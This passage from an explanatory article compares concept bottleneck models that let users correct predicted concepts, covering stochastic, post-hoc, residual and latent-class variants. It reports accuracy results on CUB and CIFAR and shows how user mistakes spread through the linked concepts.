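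Despite this, accuracy on artificial data, bird images and CIFAR-10 rose faster than in models that treat concepts separately, especially over the first few corrections. A rival model that predicts concepts one after another caught up only when users had corrected nearly all of them. Park later found that the stochastic model's accuracy dropped after the first few corrections on the two CIFAR datasets, and attributes this to the large changes the rule makes when a concept is very uncertain.

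### Adding the links afterwards

Training a new model isn't always possible. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna et al., 2025) leaves a trained concept bottleneck model unchanged and adds a small module that predicts the covariance of its logits. The module took about 12 minutes to train, compared with more than two hours to train a stochastic model from scratch.

On CUB, the module raised accuracy before any corrections from 67.4% to 68.4%. Hoffmann and colleagues also averaged accuracy over every stage from no corrections to all 112. The module raised this average from 95.5% to 96.8%, slightly above the 96.7% of a stochastic model trained from scratch. It did worse than that model when users made only a few corrections, which is more realistic. Training the module with simulated corrections raised its average to 97.0%, but took almost four hours.

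The comparison may unfairly favor the module, because the stochastic model identified only 65.5% of birds before corrections, while Vandenhirtz and colleagues had reported 68.2% for the same version. Hoffmann and colleagues also tested only one collection. Still, switching the module off restores the original predictions exactly, which is useful for a hospital whose model has already passed a regulator's review.

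### When the concepts leave something out

A correction can help only as far as the listed concepts determine the answer. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) address this limit in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* by adding unnamed variables, called residuals, which carry useful information that the concepts miss. The concepts and residuals share one Gaussian distribution, so correcting a concept also updates the residuals.

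The gain is large when many concepts are missing. With only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts, the residual model identified 68.2% of birds before any corrections, compared with 49.0% for the ordinary stochastic model. After users corrected all 22 concepts, its accuracy exceeded 90%. A linear classifier given the true values of the same concepts reached 84.9%, so the residuals supplied information that the concepts lacked.

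But the head can also learn to rely on the residuals instead of the concepts. For this reason, correcting the concepts barely changed accuracy when Marcou and colleagues used 500 residuals and ordinary training. When they added a loss that penalized wrong predictions made with all the concepts corrected, corrections worked about as well with 500 residuals as with 20.

The residual model allows this leakage by design. Marcou and colleagues cite a 2026 argument that some leakage is benign because it adds information while leaving corrections effective. Their results support this for accuracy. However, part of each prediction now depends on unnamed variables, which nobody can check against the image. A concept in the residual model can respond properly to a correction and still be only a small part of the explanation.

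### Exact updates and mistaken users

Park's latent-class model, which describes each image as a mixture of typical concept profiles, avoids the problem of choosing a logit. A correction changes only the probabilities of the profiles, by Bayes' rule. Take the earlier photograph that is equally likely to show an all-black bird or a brown one. The wings are black with probability 0.95 under the first profile and 0.05 under the second. If the user says that they are black, the all-black profile rises from 0.50 to 0.95. The probability of a black body becomes

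(0.95 × 0.90) + (0.05 × 0.10) = 0.86,

up from 0.50. The calculation is exact under the model and needs no search. In Park's timing test, a batch of corrections took 1–3 milliseconds, compared with about a second for the stochastic model.

The table compares final accuracy in a simulation where a user corrects the most uncertain concept first. The averages cover every stage of correction.

| | No links between concepts | Gaussian logits | Concept profiles |
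|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, after five corrections | 76.8% | 87.5% | 96.9% |
| CUB, average | 96.0% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10, average | 81.9% | 83.0% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100, average | 45.2% | 48.5% | 51.0% |

The result after five corrections on CUB is impressive, but real users would probably gain less. Because CUB's labels are the same for every bird of a species, a few correct answers can rule out most species. The simulated user also knows the label even when the photograph doesn't show the feature, whereas a person who can't see the wings could only guess. The smaller gains on the CIFAR collections, where labels differ between images of the same category, are probably a better guide to what real users would gain.

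Updating other concepts also spreads a user's mistakes. Vandenhirtz and colleagues had left this problem for future work, and Park tested it by making some of the user's answers wrong. When 20% of the answers were wrong on CUB, linking concepts no longer improved average accuracy, which was 82.3% for the profiles, 82.7% for Gaussian logits and 83.0% for the model without links.

The profile model can allow for such mistakes. If users are wrong 20% of the time, someone looking at an all-black bird will call its wings black with probability

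(0.8 × 0.95) + (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.77,

and someone looking at a brown one will do so with probability 0.23. The same answer now raises the probability of a black body to 0.72 instead of 0.86. An answer that conflicts with several others has little effect. With this change, average accuracy on CUB rose from 82.3% to 93.7%, while the best result for the other two models was 84.0%.

Giving the teacher's mark a noise variance above zero serves the same purpose for essays. Both methods require knowing how often, or by how much, users are wrong. Park's model used the true error rate, and the simulated users made mistakes at random. Real users are more likely to make mistakes on the blurred photographs and ambiguous essays that also mislead the model, and in those cases their answers add less information than the update assumes.
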